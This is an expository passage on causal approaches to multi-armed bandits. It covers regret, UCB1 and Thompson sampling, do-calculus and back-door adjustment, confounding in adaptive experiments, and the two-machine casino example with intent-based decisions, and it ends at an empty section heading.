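# Causal approaches to bandit problems: confounding, data fusion and causal bandits

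## Bandit problems, causal graphs and the do-operator

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it, but learns nothing about the rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 for clinical trials and Robbins later gave it its modern form, according to the historical notes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements, and shops use them to set prices.

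Causal inference is the study of what an action brings about, as opposed to what tends to go with it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of visits to the doctor. People who go are ill more often than people who don't, but staying away doesn't make people healthier. Since about 2015, researchers have applied causal inference to bandit problems. Playing an action is an intervention, but much of the data a learner could reuse comes from people who chose their actions for their own reasons.

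### Arms, rewards and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets up the basic problem with K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In round t the learner plays an arm a_t and sees a reward between 0 and 1. Each play of arm a draws a reward independently from a fixed distribution with mean μ(a), which the learner does not know. The learner has to spend some rounds exploring arms that may turn out badly, and wants to spend the rest on the arm that looks best.

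Total reward is a poor yardstick, since some problems simply pay better than others. The usual measure compares the learner with someone who knew the best arm and played it every time. If μ_max is the mean of the best arm, then

R(T) = μ_max · T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)]

is the cumulative regret after T rounds, with the best single arm as the benchmark. Suppose drug A cures 40% of patients and drug B cures 20%. Every patient who gets B adds 0.2 to the regret, and a doctor who gives B to everybody runs up 0.2T. A learner is making progress if its regret grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

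Sometimes the rewards during the trials hardly matter, as when an agency has a budget of T trials and then recommends one drug for good. The measure of performance is then simple regret, μ_max − E[μ(â)], where â is the arm the learner recommends at the end. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) uses this measure for drug and policy testing. A learner with low cumulative regret can also achieve low simple regret by recommending the arm it played in a randomly drawn round. Its expected simple regret is then exactly R(T)/T, where R(T) is the expected cumulative regret. Low simple regret does not imply low cumulative regret, however. A learner that alternates the arms until the end plays bad ones in a fixed share of rounds, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to T, but its simple regret falls almost exponentially once T is large enough for the problem.

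In a contextual bandit, the learner observes some context before choosing an arm, such as a user's location or a patient's age. Because the best arm may depend on the context, the learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, and is compared with the best policy. Lattimore and colleagues point out that information revealed only after a choice cannot guide that choice, although it may still teach the learner something about the arms.

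### Two ways to play

A simple strategy is to try every arm N times and then commit to the one with the best average reward. Even with the best choice of N, its regret bound grows like T^(2/3), because the amount of exploration doesn't depend on the rewards the learner observes. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms adjust their exploration as rewards come in. One version, UCB1, works as follows.

1. Play each arm once.
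2. For each arm, compute the average reward so far and add a confidence radius √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm.
3. Play the arm with the highest sum, update its average and its count, and go back to step 2.

With T = 10,000, the radius is about 0.43 after 100 plays and 0.11 after 1,600. The algorithm can therefore choose an arm because its average reward is high or because it has been played few times.

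To prove that this works, suppose that every arm's true mean stays within one radius of its average throughout, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2/T². When the learner plays arm a, the sum for a is at least as high as the sum for the best arm, which is at least μ_max. But the sum for a exceeds μ(a) by at most two radii. The gap μ_max − μ(a) is therefore at most 2√(2 log T / n), so n is at most roughly 8 log T divided by the square of the gap. For the two drugs and 10,000 patients, at most about 1,840 patients get drug B, and the regret stays below about 370, compared with 2,000 if everybody got B.

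The same inequality also gives a worst-case bound that does not depend on the gaps. An arm played n times adds at most on the order of √(n log T) to the regret. The total over K arms is largest when each is played T/K times, which gives a bound of order √(KT log T). No algorithm can do much better, since Slivkins proves that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order √(KT). The proof uses problems in which one arm is slightly better than the rest. Telling a coin with a small bias ε from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and the learner has K coins to check. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that a refinement called MOSS removes the logarithm from the upper bound, so √(KT) is the standard rate. At this rate, four times as many rounds double the total regret and halve the regret per round, while a hundred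 times as many arms multiply the total by ten.

Thompson sampling achieves nearly the same rate. For rewards of 0 or 1, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean. Each distribution starts uniform and, after s successes and f failures, becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. In each round the learner draws one value at random from each arm's distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. An arm with eight successes and two failures has a distribution centred near 0.75. An arm with one of each has a distribution centred on 0.5, but spread so widely that it still sometimes produces the highest draw. The learner therefore plays each arm with exactly the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Agrawal and Goyal proved a regret bound of order √(KT log T) for the method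 in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), and the bound holds even if the uniform starting distribution does not describe the real world.

### Structural causal models and do(x)

Neither algorithm requires an explanation of why an arm yields its rewards. Causal models provide one. A structural causal model consists of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; observed variables V; a function for each observed variable, which sets its value from some of the other variables; and a probability distribution over U.

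Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write a two-armed bandit in this form in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Setting one of their constants to 0.2 gives the following example. A patient's age U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give drug A to patients with U of at least 0.8 and drug B to everyone else. A patient on drug A recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on drug B recovers if U is below 0.2. The treatment X has its own equation, which describes the physicians' habit. Bandit models normally omit that equation because the learner chooses the treatment.

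A causal graph shows the structure of such a model without its numerical details. It has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the function for the second takes the first as an input. A double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a background variable. The arrows never form a cycle. In the clinic, an arrow runs from X to the recovery Y. If nobody records age, a double-headed arrow joins them too, because age is then an unobserved confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both the action and the reward. The graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one. The graph alone doesn't show which arm is best, because it would look the same if the two drugs swapped their effects.

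The operation do(x) sets X to the value x from outside. In the model, it replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into X. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model, and the mean reward μ(x) of a bandit arm is the expected value of Y under do(x).

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) can be quite different from P(y | do(x)). Among the clinic's past patients, everyone on drug A is old and nobody recovers, so P(recovery | A) is 0. Those on drug B have ages spread evenly below 0.8, and a quarter of them recover. Under an intervention, the treated patients have the same age distribution as the population, and the recovery rates are 40% for A and 20% for B, so ranking the drugs by the clinic's records puts them in the wrong order.

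### Adjusting for a common cause

Correcting the records requires two changes to the example. The clinic now notes whether each patient is old (U of at least 0.8) or young, and the physicians depart from their habit for one patient in ten, picked at random. The following table shows the average results for a thousand patients.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Young (800 patients) | 40 of 80 recover (50%) | 180 of 720 recover (25%) |
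| Old (200 patients) | 0 of 180 recover | 0 of 20 recover |
| All | 40 of 260 recover (15%) | 180 of 740 recover (24%) |

Drug B still looks better overall, although drug A does twice as well among the young and neither drug helps the old. Back-door adjustment takes the recovery rate in each age group and weights it by the size of that group in the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

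For drug A this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%, and for drug B 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% = 20%, which are the true effects. The raw conditional probability is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights the young by their share among those who received the drug. For drug A that share is 31% instead of 80%. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, define confounding bias as the difference between the two sums.

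The formula works only if some patients in each age group received each drug. In the original clinic, physicians never gave drug A to young patients, so the 50% in the top row would be missing, however many records the clinic kept.

### Which variables to adjust for

In larger graphs it is less obvious what z should contain. The test for this is d-separation, which reads off the graph whether one set of variables can carry information about another. A path between two nodes is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z blocks a path in either of two situations:

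- the path passes through a member of Z that sends out an arrow along the path, as in X → Z → Y or X ← Z → Y;
- the path contains a collider, a node where two arrowheads meet as in X → C ← Y, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.

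The clause about colliders is needed because conditioning on a common effect can create an association between its causes. Suppose a clinic assigns the drugs by coin toss and then telephones every patient who is old or took drug A. Drug and age are unrelated among all patients, but they are closely related among those called, since any young patient on that list must have taken drug A.

A set Z is suitable for adjustment if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path, which is any path between X and Y with an arrow pointing into X. Back-door paths carry spurious association. Adjusting for one common cause may not be enough, and can even open a new path. In one of Bareinboim and Pearl's graphs, a variable is both a common cause of X and Y and a collider between two other causes, so adjusting for it alone leaves a bias. Also adjusting for any one of several variables along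 the newly opened path removes the bias.

### Truncated factorisation and the do-calculus

If the data contain every common cause, there is an even more direct way to compute interventions. A distribution that follows a causal graph is a product with one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable's value given its parents (the variables with arrows directly into it). For the clinic with age group z, the product is

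P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

An intervention on X changes only how X gets its value. So the factor P(x | z) drops out and the others stay:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z).

This is the truncated factorisation. Summing it over z gives back the adjustment formula. In the clinic's records, the share of patients who are young, take drug A and recover is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4%. The 0.1 is the proportion of young patients to whom physicians give drug A. The intervention removes this factor, so the share becomes 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

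Hidden common causes require more general tools. In 1995, Pearl introduced the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states the rules for any disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W in a graph G, where (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) means that X and W together d-separate Y from Z.

**Rule 1** lets us add or drop an observation of Z if it carries no further information about Y once X is fixed and W is known:
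P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G without the arrows into X.

**Rule 2** exchanges an action for an observation. Setting Z and observing Z give the same distribution for Y if no back-door path from Z to Y remains open.
P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) holds in G after removing the arrows into X and out of Z.

**Rule 3** allows an action on Z to be added or dropped when it cannot affect Y:
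P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G after removing the arrows into X and Z(W). Here Z(W) is the set of nodes in Z that are not ancestors of any node in W once the arrows into X are removed.

Back-door adjustment follows from two applications of the do-calculus rules. The law of total probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), where z is age in the clinic example. If the arrow out of X is removed from the clinic's graph, the only path from X to Y runs through age. Conditioning on age blocks that path, so rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). If the arrow into X is removed instead, the only path from X to age is blocked by the collider Y, so rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z).

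The rules also reach effects that adjustment cannot. Suppose nobody records age, but the clinic measures a blood marker M through which the drugs do all their work and which age does not otherwise affect. Then the front-door formula holds:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', m) P(x')

It computes the effect of the drug on the marker, then the effect of the marker on recovery while adjusting for the drug, and combines them.

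### When data can and cannot settle an effect

Identifying the effect of an intervention means expressing it in terms of distributions that can be estimated from the available data. Formally, an effect is identified if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the data also imply the same effect.

An effect is not identified if two models produce the same observational data but give different values for the effect. Without the rows for age, the clinic's table shows that 4% of patients took drug A and recovered, 22% took A and did not, 18% took B and recovered, and 56% took B and did not. The model with age produces these figures, but so does a model in which age makes no difference, physicians give drug A to a random 26% of patients, and drugs A and B cure 15% and 24% of the patients who take them. Drug A is the better arm only in the model with age.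 More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. A bandit learner can distinguish them by playing both arms, but it incurs regret whenever it plays the worse one.

Pearl proved that the three rules never lead from true statements to false ones, and conjectured that they suffice to identify every effect that can be identified. Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), and Shpitser and Pearl, in separate work, proved the conjecture. So if no sequence of the rules can remove the do(·) from an expression such as P(y | do(x)), the effect is not identified from observational data and the graph alone. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes the search for such a sequence as a routine task for a computer. These results assume that the graph is correct, and a wrong graph can yield a formula that gives the wrong effect.

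### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come in three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Observational quantities such as P(y | x) describe associations in data collected without intervention. Interventional quantities such as P(y | do(x)) describe what follows an action. Counterfactual quantities concern what would have happened to the same cases under a different action. Y_a(u) denotes the outcome that case u would have had under action a.

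Of the 560 patients in the clinic who took drug B and did not recover, the model's equations imply that 180 (32%), those with U between 0.2 and 0.4, would have recovered on drug A. Even a perfect randomised trial could not establish this figure. If young patients' responses to the two drugs were independent, with the same cure rates of 50% and 25%, every trial and every record would look the same, but the figure would be 48%. It depends on how each patient's responses to the two drugs are related, and a trial cannot measure this because it never observes both responses in the same patient.

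Some counterfactual questions are less demanding. Schulte and Poupart distinguish hindsight questions, which take the outcome into account as the last one did, from what-if questions, which take only the action into account. One what-if question is how the 740 patients whose physician chose drug B would have fared on drug A. In the clinic, 360 of them (49%) would have recovered. This recovery rate is an intent-specific reward, E[Y_a | X = x], which is the expected reward of action a among cases where the original inclination was x.

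### Data fusion, and where causal knowledge helps a bandit

Learners often have more than one kind of data. Observational data record actions that people or systems chose in their usual way. Experimental data record actions assigned by randomisation or by another rule unrelated to the unobserved confounders. Bareinboim and Pearl use the term data fusion for combining datasets gathered under different conditions. The datasets may differ in who chose the actions, in the population, or in how cases entered the sample. They also include experiments that randomise another variable to learn about X. Instruments, which are variables that push people towards a treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome, are a special case of this.

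Simple pooling does not work, because the average of the 15% recovery rate in the clinic's records and the 40% in a randomised trial of drug A does not correspond to any particular effect. Data fusion instead uses the causal graph to decide which parts of each dataset carry over. Pearl's example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, the effects within each age group carry over, and the analyst weights them by New York's age distribution. The same reweighting changes the clinic's recovery rates of 40% and 20% to 25% and 12.5% for a town where half the patients are old.

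A learner can use causal knowledge at three points in a bandit problem. One is when it interprets past data. A learner that relies on the clinic's overall figures and settles on drug B loses 0.2 per patient for as long as it plays, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If age is recorded and the learner has the right graph, it can identify the best arm from the same table before the first round.

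Causal graphs also let a learner share information between arms. Standard algorithms treat the arms as unrelated, which is why their regret has a factor of √K, where K is the number of arms. In a causal bandit, as Lattimore and colleagues define it, each arm is an intervention on one or more variables in a known graph, and the learner sees the values that the other variables took in that round. The ordinary K-armed bandit is the special case of a graph with one arrow, from the choice to the reward. In richer graphs, trying one arm can also provide evidence about others.

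Causal knowledge can also help a learner choose which arms to consider. If the learner can set each of ten binary variables to 0 or 1 or leave it alone, it has 3^10 = 59,049 possible interventions, too many to try one by one. The graph can show before play begins that some interventions cannot beat others. Lattimore and colleagues note that such pruning may help even a learner that observes only the reward in each round.

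## An athlete and a coach: when a bandit's own data already show causal effects

The clinic's records were misleading because physicians chose drugs by patients' age, which nobody recorded. A bandit algorithm chooses arms using its past results and perhaps a random number, and it has a record of both. Schulte and Poupart conclude that such a learner can estimate the effects of its actions without a causal model. Their argument covers reinforcement learning in general, where an action may also change the situation the learner faces next. A bandit problem is the special case with one-step decisions.

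### Why a learner's own choices are unconfounded

A reward comes after an action, so it cannot have caused that action. If ordinary conditional probabilities misstate an action's effect, the learner must therefore have failed to account for some earlier variable that influenced both the action and the reward. Schulte and Poupart rule this out in three steps for online learning, in which the learner learns from the results of its own actions.

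1. An online learner carries out the policy that generates its data, so that policy can respond only to things the learner observes. The exploring policy and the policy it ends up with may differ. A learner that follows its best guess 90% of the time and otherwise picks an arm at random still bases both on the same observations.
2. The learner's observations therefore include every cause of its actions, apart from random numbers that affect nothing else. Schulte and Poupart call this action sufficiency.
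3. Under action sufficiency, seeing an action and setting it come to the same thing. If o stands for the observations, P(y | o, do(x)) = P(y | o, x).

The third step follows from the truncated factorisation. P(y | o, x) is the ratio P(y, o, x) / P(o, x), and its numerator and denominator expand into sums of products with one factor per variable. The factor for the action is the probability of x given its parents. Since o fixes those parents, this factor is the same in every term and cancels. The intervention do(x) deletes only that factor, so the remaining ratio is P(y | o, do(x)).

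The learner does not need to know the graph, because the equality holds for any graph in which the observations include the causes of the action. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how this has shaped the field's habits. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data and could vary the actions at will, while economists mostly work with choices that other people made for unrecorded reasons.

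### What the coach gets wrong

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the argument with a sport such as hockey or soccer. A player is healthy or injured and is close to the goal or far away, and the goalkeeper is healthy or injured. Each of these three variables takes either value with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Healthy players near the goal always shoot, and nobody else does. A shot scores if and only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured.

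A coach studies match data that include positions, shots and goals, but not injuries. Half of all shots from close range go in, so P(goal | close, shot) = 1/2. Only healthy players took those shots, however, because injured players don't shoot. If the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, that player is healthy only half the time, and an injured player never scores, so P(goal | close, do(shot)) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

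The athlete knows their own health. When they were healthy and close, half of their shots scored, and shots ordered under those conditions would also score half the time. The coach's data come from the same matches but omit the athlete's health, which is a common cause of shooting and scoring.

The coach's error carries over to longer plans. Suppose a pass keeps the ball near the goal half the time, a shot always ends the attack, and the coach tells players near the goal to toss a coin between shooting and passing. Let V be the chance that the attack ends in a goal. Using the recorded success rate of 1/2 for shots, the coach calculates V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, which gives V = 1/3. Using the true effect of 1/4 instead gives V = 1/6, so the coach expects twice as many goals as the plan will produce.

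Hidden variables cause no bias if each influences only the action or only the reward. Neither the athlete nor the coach can see whether the goalkeeper is injured, but this creates no bias because the goalkeeper's health doesn't influence the decision to shoot. In another version of the example, the athlete's health affects whether they shoot but not whether they score. The coach then gets the right answer, 1/2, without knowing anyone's health. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise states that conditional and interventional quantities agree when some variables are hidden but there is no confounding, and differ when there are hidden common causes.

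Online learning is therefore sufficient for unconfounded data, but not necessary. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was first trained on recorded games between human masters. Those records came from other players, but the program could see the board, which shows everything that matters in Go. In the journal version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) ask whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data. The coach could not carry out "shoot if healthy and close", because the coach doesn't know who is healthy. Bareinboim and colleagues, who favour causal models for reinforcement learning generally, make the compatible point that several decision problems can fit the same data and call for different decisions unless the analyst says how the data arose.

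One objection is that people do not always know what causes their choices, and the two-machine casino example depends on this. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's interface defines its inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program. This reply is convincing for a bandit algorithm that picks its own arms, but it doesn't apply when the algorithm advises a person whose inclinations have causes that are not among the program's inputs.

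### What if, and what if in hindsight

Online data also answer some counterfactual questions. An athlete who passed may ask whether a shot would have scored. If the athlete knows every cause of the decision to pass, the decision adds no information about the situation. Schulte and Poupart prove that under this condition, called action sufficiency, the answer is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the other action. For a healthy athlete close to the goal, that probability is 1/2, the success rate of their past shots in that situation.

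The coach does learn something from the player's decision. A player who was close and didn't shoot must have been injured, and would not have scored. The intent-specific rewards for a shot are therefore 1/2 among players who chose to shoot and 0 among those who held back. Their average is 1/4, which is the reward when players are ordered to shoot.

Hindsight questions also use the outcome. Suppose the healthy athlete passes, and the team keeps the ball and scores a moment later. To compute the chance that a shot in place of the pass would have scored, Schulte and Poupart first update their beliefs about the hidden variables, using everything that happened. A goal is possible only against an injured goalkeeper, so the goalkeeper must be injured. They then change the action from a pass to a shot and work out the result with the model's equations. The shot would certainly have scored, although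 without hindsight the chance was 1/2.

As with the clinic's patients, the data alone could not determine the answer. An attack ends with the first shot, so the athlete would see the same frequencies if every shot by a healthy player were an independent coin toss. In that case, the answer would be 1/2.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner does not need hindsight to choose its next arm, because each round draws new background variables and only the mean rewards matter. Hindsight can still help with learning over many steps. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments in which Sun and colleagues used a causal model to generate imagined outcomes of actions not taken, and found that this sped up the search for a good policy.

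### The learner's own actions are not evidence

A learner can see every cause of its actions and still misuse them. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, imagine a statistician who fits a model to a time series. She observes the first value, x₁, and has the model simulate a second, x₂. She would not revise the model in light of x₂, since the model produced it. Now suppose the source of the series waits for her simulated value and then returns a third value, x₃, that depends on it. She should learn from x₃, taking into account that she sent x₂, but x₂ itself is still no evidence. If θ stands for the model's unknown parameters, the right update is

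p(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ).

Ordinary conditioning would add a factor p(x₂ | x₁, θ), as though the world had chosen x₂.

Ortega and Braun apply this to an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, but knows the best behaviour in each possible one. Their Bayesian control rule draws an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best behaviour for that environment, and updates the beliefs using only what the environment returns. In a bandit problem with rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform starting beliefs, this is Thompson sampling with the Beta distributions described earlier. According to *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010), the rule is meant to predict effects given their causes, and the agent's actions are the causes.

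The other update can go badly wrong, as a small example shows. A doctor considers two hypotheses equally likely: drug A cures 40% of patients and drug B 20%, or the reverse. The doctor draws the first hypothesis and gives drug A, but the patient does not recover. This failure had probability 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so belief in the first should fall from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%.

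Suppose the doctor also treats the choice of drug A as evidence. Someone who knew that the second hypothesis was true would have given drug B, so the choice of A has probability 0 under that hypothesis. The doctor's belief in the first hypothesis therefore rises to 100%, even after a failure, and the doctor prescribes drug A forever. The first draw picks the worse drug half the time. When it does, cumulative regret over 10,000 patients is 2,000 compared with always giving the better drug. The average over both cases is 1,000.

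The mistake is in how the doctor's choice is modeled. The true cure rates influence that choice only through past results, which the doctor already has. A model that reflects this also gives the right update under ordinary conditioning, which agrees with Schulte and Poupart. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that virtually every adaptive control method conditions on actions in the ordinary way and works. UCB1 and the usual form of Thompson sampling never make the mistake, because they update their estimate for each arm using only that arm's rewards.

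### When the allocation itself confounds

The equality between seeing and doing holds when we condition on the causes of the action. Standard bandit algorithms instead average an arm's rewards over all rounds, without conditioning on the history that led them to play it. This is safe if each arm's reward distribution stays the same, as the usual regret proofs assume. If conditions change, the averages can rank the arms incorrectly.

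Suppose a website tests two page layouts and revises its allocation once a day. On the first day it shows layout A to 90 visitors and layout B to 10. B does better, so on the second day the site reverses the proportions. Both layouts happen to do badly that day.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 45 of 90 succeed (50%) | 6 of 10 succeed (60%) |
| Day 2 | 1 of 10 succeeds (10%) | 18 of 90 succeed (20%) |
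| Both days | 46 of 100 succeed (46%) | 24 of 100 succeed (24%) |

B's success rate is ten percentage points higher than A's on each day, but its overall success rate is about half of A's. The site had a good reason to switch to B, but the switch put most of B's plays on the bad day. A learner that compares only the overall rates will now switch back to A. If the ten-point difference persists, its cumulative regret against always showing B will grow by 0.1 per visitor.

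The day is a common cause of the layout shown and the result. It is observed, so Schulte and Poupart's equality holds within each day, and the error comes from pooling the days. Back-door adjustment with equal weight on the two days gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% for A and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for B. A randomised trial that split the visitors evenly on both days would have produced the same figures from its raw totals, even if nobody had considered the effect of the day.

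Qin and Russo (2022) analyse this weakness of bandit experiments in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*. A randomised trial keeps the probability of each arm constant, so good and bad periods affect all arms alike. A bandit algorithm loses that protection because it moves plays towards the better arms to increase reward. In *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, Russo (2022) calls confounding the primary concern behind classical randomised trials.

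Qin and Russo study an experimenter who wants to choose one arm for everybody, such as a single price for future weeks. In each round the experimenter observes a context, such as the day of the week or the user's country, and each arm's mean reward is a linear function of that context. The experimenter knows how common each context is in the population. Their remedy is deconfounded Thompson sampling.

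1. From all past contexts, arms and rewards, compute a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward in every context.
2. Draw one set of values from this distribution, and average each arm's values over contexts with the population's weights.
3. Play the arm with the highest average, then update the distribution with the result.

The algorithm uses context to interpret past rewards but doesn't use the current context to choose the next arm. After the last round, it recommends the arm with the highest expected average reward across the population.

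The regret bound depends on how much the experimenter could have learned so far. Qin and Russo measure this with attainable precision, defined as one divided by the variance that would remain in the estimate of an arm's population average if the experimenter had played that arm in every past round. With k arms, the expected regret in a round, relative to the best arm for the population, is at most of order √(k log k / attainable precision), up to a factor that is constant when single rewards are noisy. Under stable conditions, attainable precision grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which gives the usual rate for Thompson sampling. In a week-long experiment, it rises sharply at the start of each new day, because no algorithm can learn how a price performs on the seventh day before that day arrives.

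In Qin and Russo's simulation, a retailer tests prices on 100 customers a day for a week. With the days shuffled, every algorithm they compared found a near-optimal price. With the days in order, ordinary Thompson sampling failed to find the best price by the end of the week. Deconfounded Thompson sampling and a fixed rotation through the prices both found it, and deconfounded Thompson sampling incurred less regret during the week. Qin and Russo used the correct statistical model to choose the final price in every case, so ordinary Thompson sampling failed because of the data it had collected. It had hardly tried some prices on some days, and adjusting for the day at the end could not make up for that, just as adjusting for age could not help the clinic whose physicians never gave drug A to the young.

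More surprisingly, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that adjusted for the day failed too. Qin and Russo explain this with an example that has two arms, two days and no noise. An arm's value on each day has a prior variance of 1 for the first arm and 3 for the second, so the standard deviation of the two-day average is 0.71 for the first and 1.22 for the second. The algorithm begins with the second arm because it is more uncertain. One play reveals that arm's value for day one, but its average still has a standard deviation of 0.87 because its value for day two is unknown. Unless the first result was poor, the second arm keeps the higher confidence bound, and the algorithm plays it all day without learning anything more. Once day two begins, the algorithm can no longer learn the first arm's value for day one. Expected simple regret therefore stays above a fixed positive level, however many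 rounds each day contains.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap by choosing at random. It plays each arm i with the probability p_i that i is the best, so the inverse of the best arm's probability of play has expected value Σ_i p_i × (1/p_i) = k. An even trial of k arms gives the same value, since it plays each arm with probability 1/k. By this measure, Thompson sampling explores the best arm as much as an even trial does, while exploring arms that are probably bad less.

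These guarantees require the recorded contexts to explain all the changes in rewards over time, and the proof of the main bound assumes normal distributions for the noise and the prior beliefs. The simulated data also came from the model that the algorithm assumes, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

If nobody knows why rewards change, the experimenter can use the time of each round as its context. But each moment then yields a reward from only one arm, so comparing arms depends on prior beliefs about how rewards drift, such as a belief that a common trend raises and lowers all arms together. Qin and Russo say that choosing how quickly rewards may drift is delicate. They expect most choices to be more robust than ordinary Thompson sampling, which amounts to assuming no drift. They also suggest that a retailer that often tests prices could set the prior from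 its past experiments.

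## The two-machine casino: choosing against one's own inclination

A bandit algorithm has a record of everything that influences its choices. People often don't, and whatever influences someone's choice of arm may also affect that arm's reward. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) studies this problem using a casino with two slot machines. Standard bandit algorithms correctly estimate each machine's average payout there, but win only two thirds as often as they could.

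### How the casino sets its payouts

The casino has found that it can predict which machine, M1 or M2, a gambler will play from whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0) and whether the machine's lights are blinking (B = 1) or not (B = 0). The four combinations are equally common. The gambler's natural choice is the exclusive-or of D and B, meaning M2 if exactly one of them equals 1 and M1 otherwise. Gamblers don't know that their choices follow this rule.

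A law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino buys machines with sensors that detect drunkenness and sets the following chances of winning. Bold type marks the machine the gambler would naturally choose.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | **10%** | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | **10%** |
| Drunk, not blinking | 40% | **20%** |
| Drunk, blinking | **20%** | 40% |

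In every row, the gambler chooses the worse machine. Those who choose M1 come equally often from the first and last rows, so they win 15% of the time. Those who choose M2 also win 15% of the time. A state inspector then recruits gamblers from the floor and assigns each one a machine by coin toss. M1 now pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does M2. The casino passes, although its ordinary customers win at half the rate the law was meant to guarantee.

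Drunkenness and blinking are the unobserved confounders here. For either machine, P(win | x) is 0.15 and P(win | do(x)) is 0.30.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tried four standard bandit algorithms on these machines, including UCB1 and Thompson sampling. None of them picked the better machine more often than chance, and their cumulative regret grew linearly. A learner that picks its own arms gets unconfounded estimates, so the algorithms correctly learned that both machines pay 30% on average. More rounds would not have helped, because they could only confirm that the two averages were equal.

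### Doing the opposite

A player who notices which machine they are about to play and takes the other one wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% overall, without knowing anything about drink or lights. Seeing both hidden variables would not improve this result, because the player already gets the better machine in every row. Compared with this player, an ordinary bandit algorithm averages 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 fewer wins per round, or 150 fewer in 1,000 rounds. A gambler who follows every inclination averages 0.30 fewer per round.

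The player's intent, the action they are inclined to take before deliberating, therefore carries information about the hidden variables. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) defines intent as the output of whatever mechanism would naturally determine the action, given the present values of all its causes. If a gambler intends to play M1, we can infer only that they are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on. That is enough to choose M2, which is better in both cases.

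A standard algorithm looks for the arm with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl replace this with a rule that depends on the intent x:

play the arm a that maximises E[Y_a | X = x].

This quantity is the intent-specific reward from the clinic example, applied here to questions such as how people about to play M1 would do on M2. They call the rule the regret decision criterion, where "regret" means wishing one had chosen differently, not the cumulative regret of bandit theory. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee later renamed it the counterfactual decision criterion.

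### Deriving the missing rate

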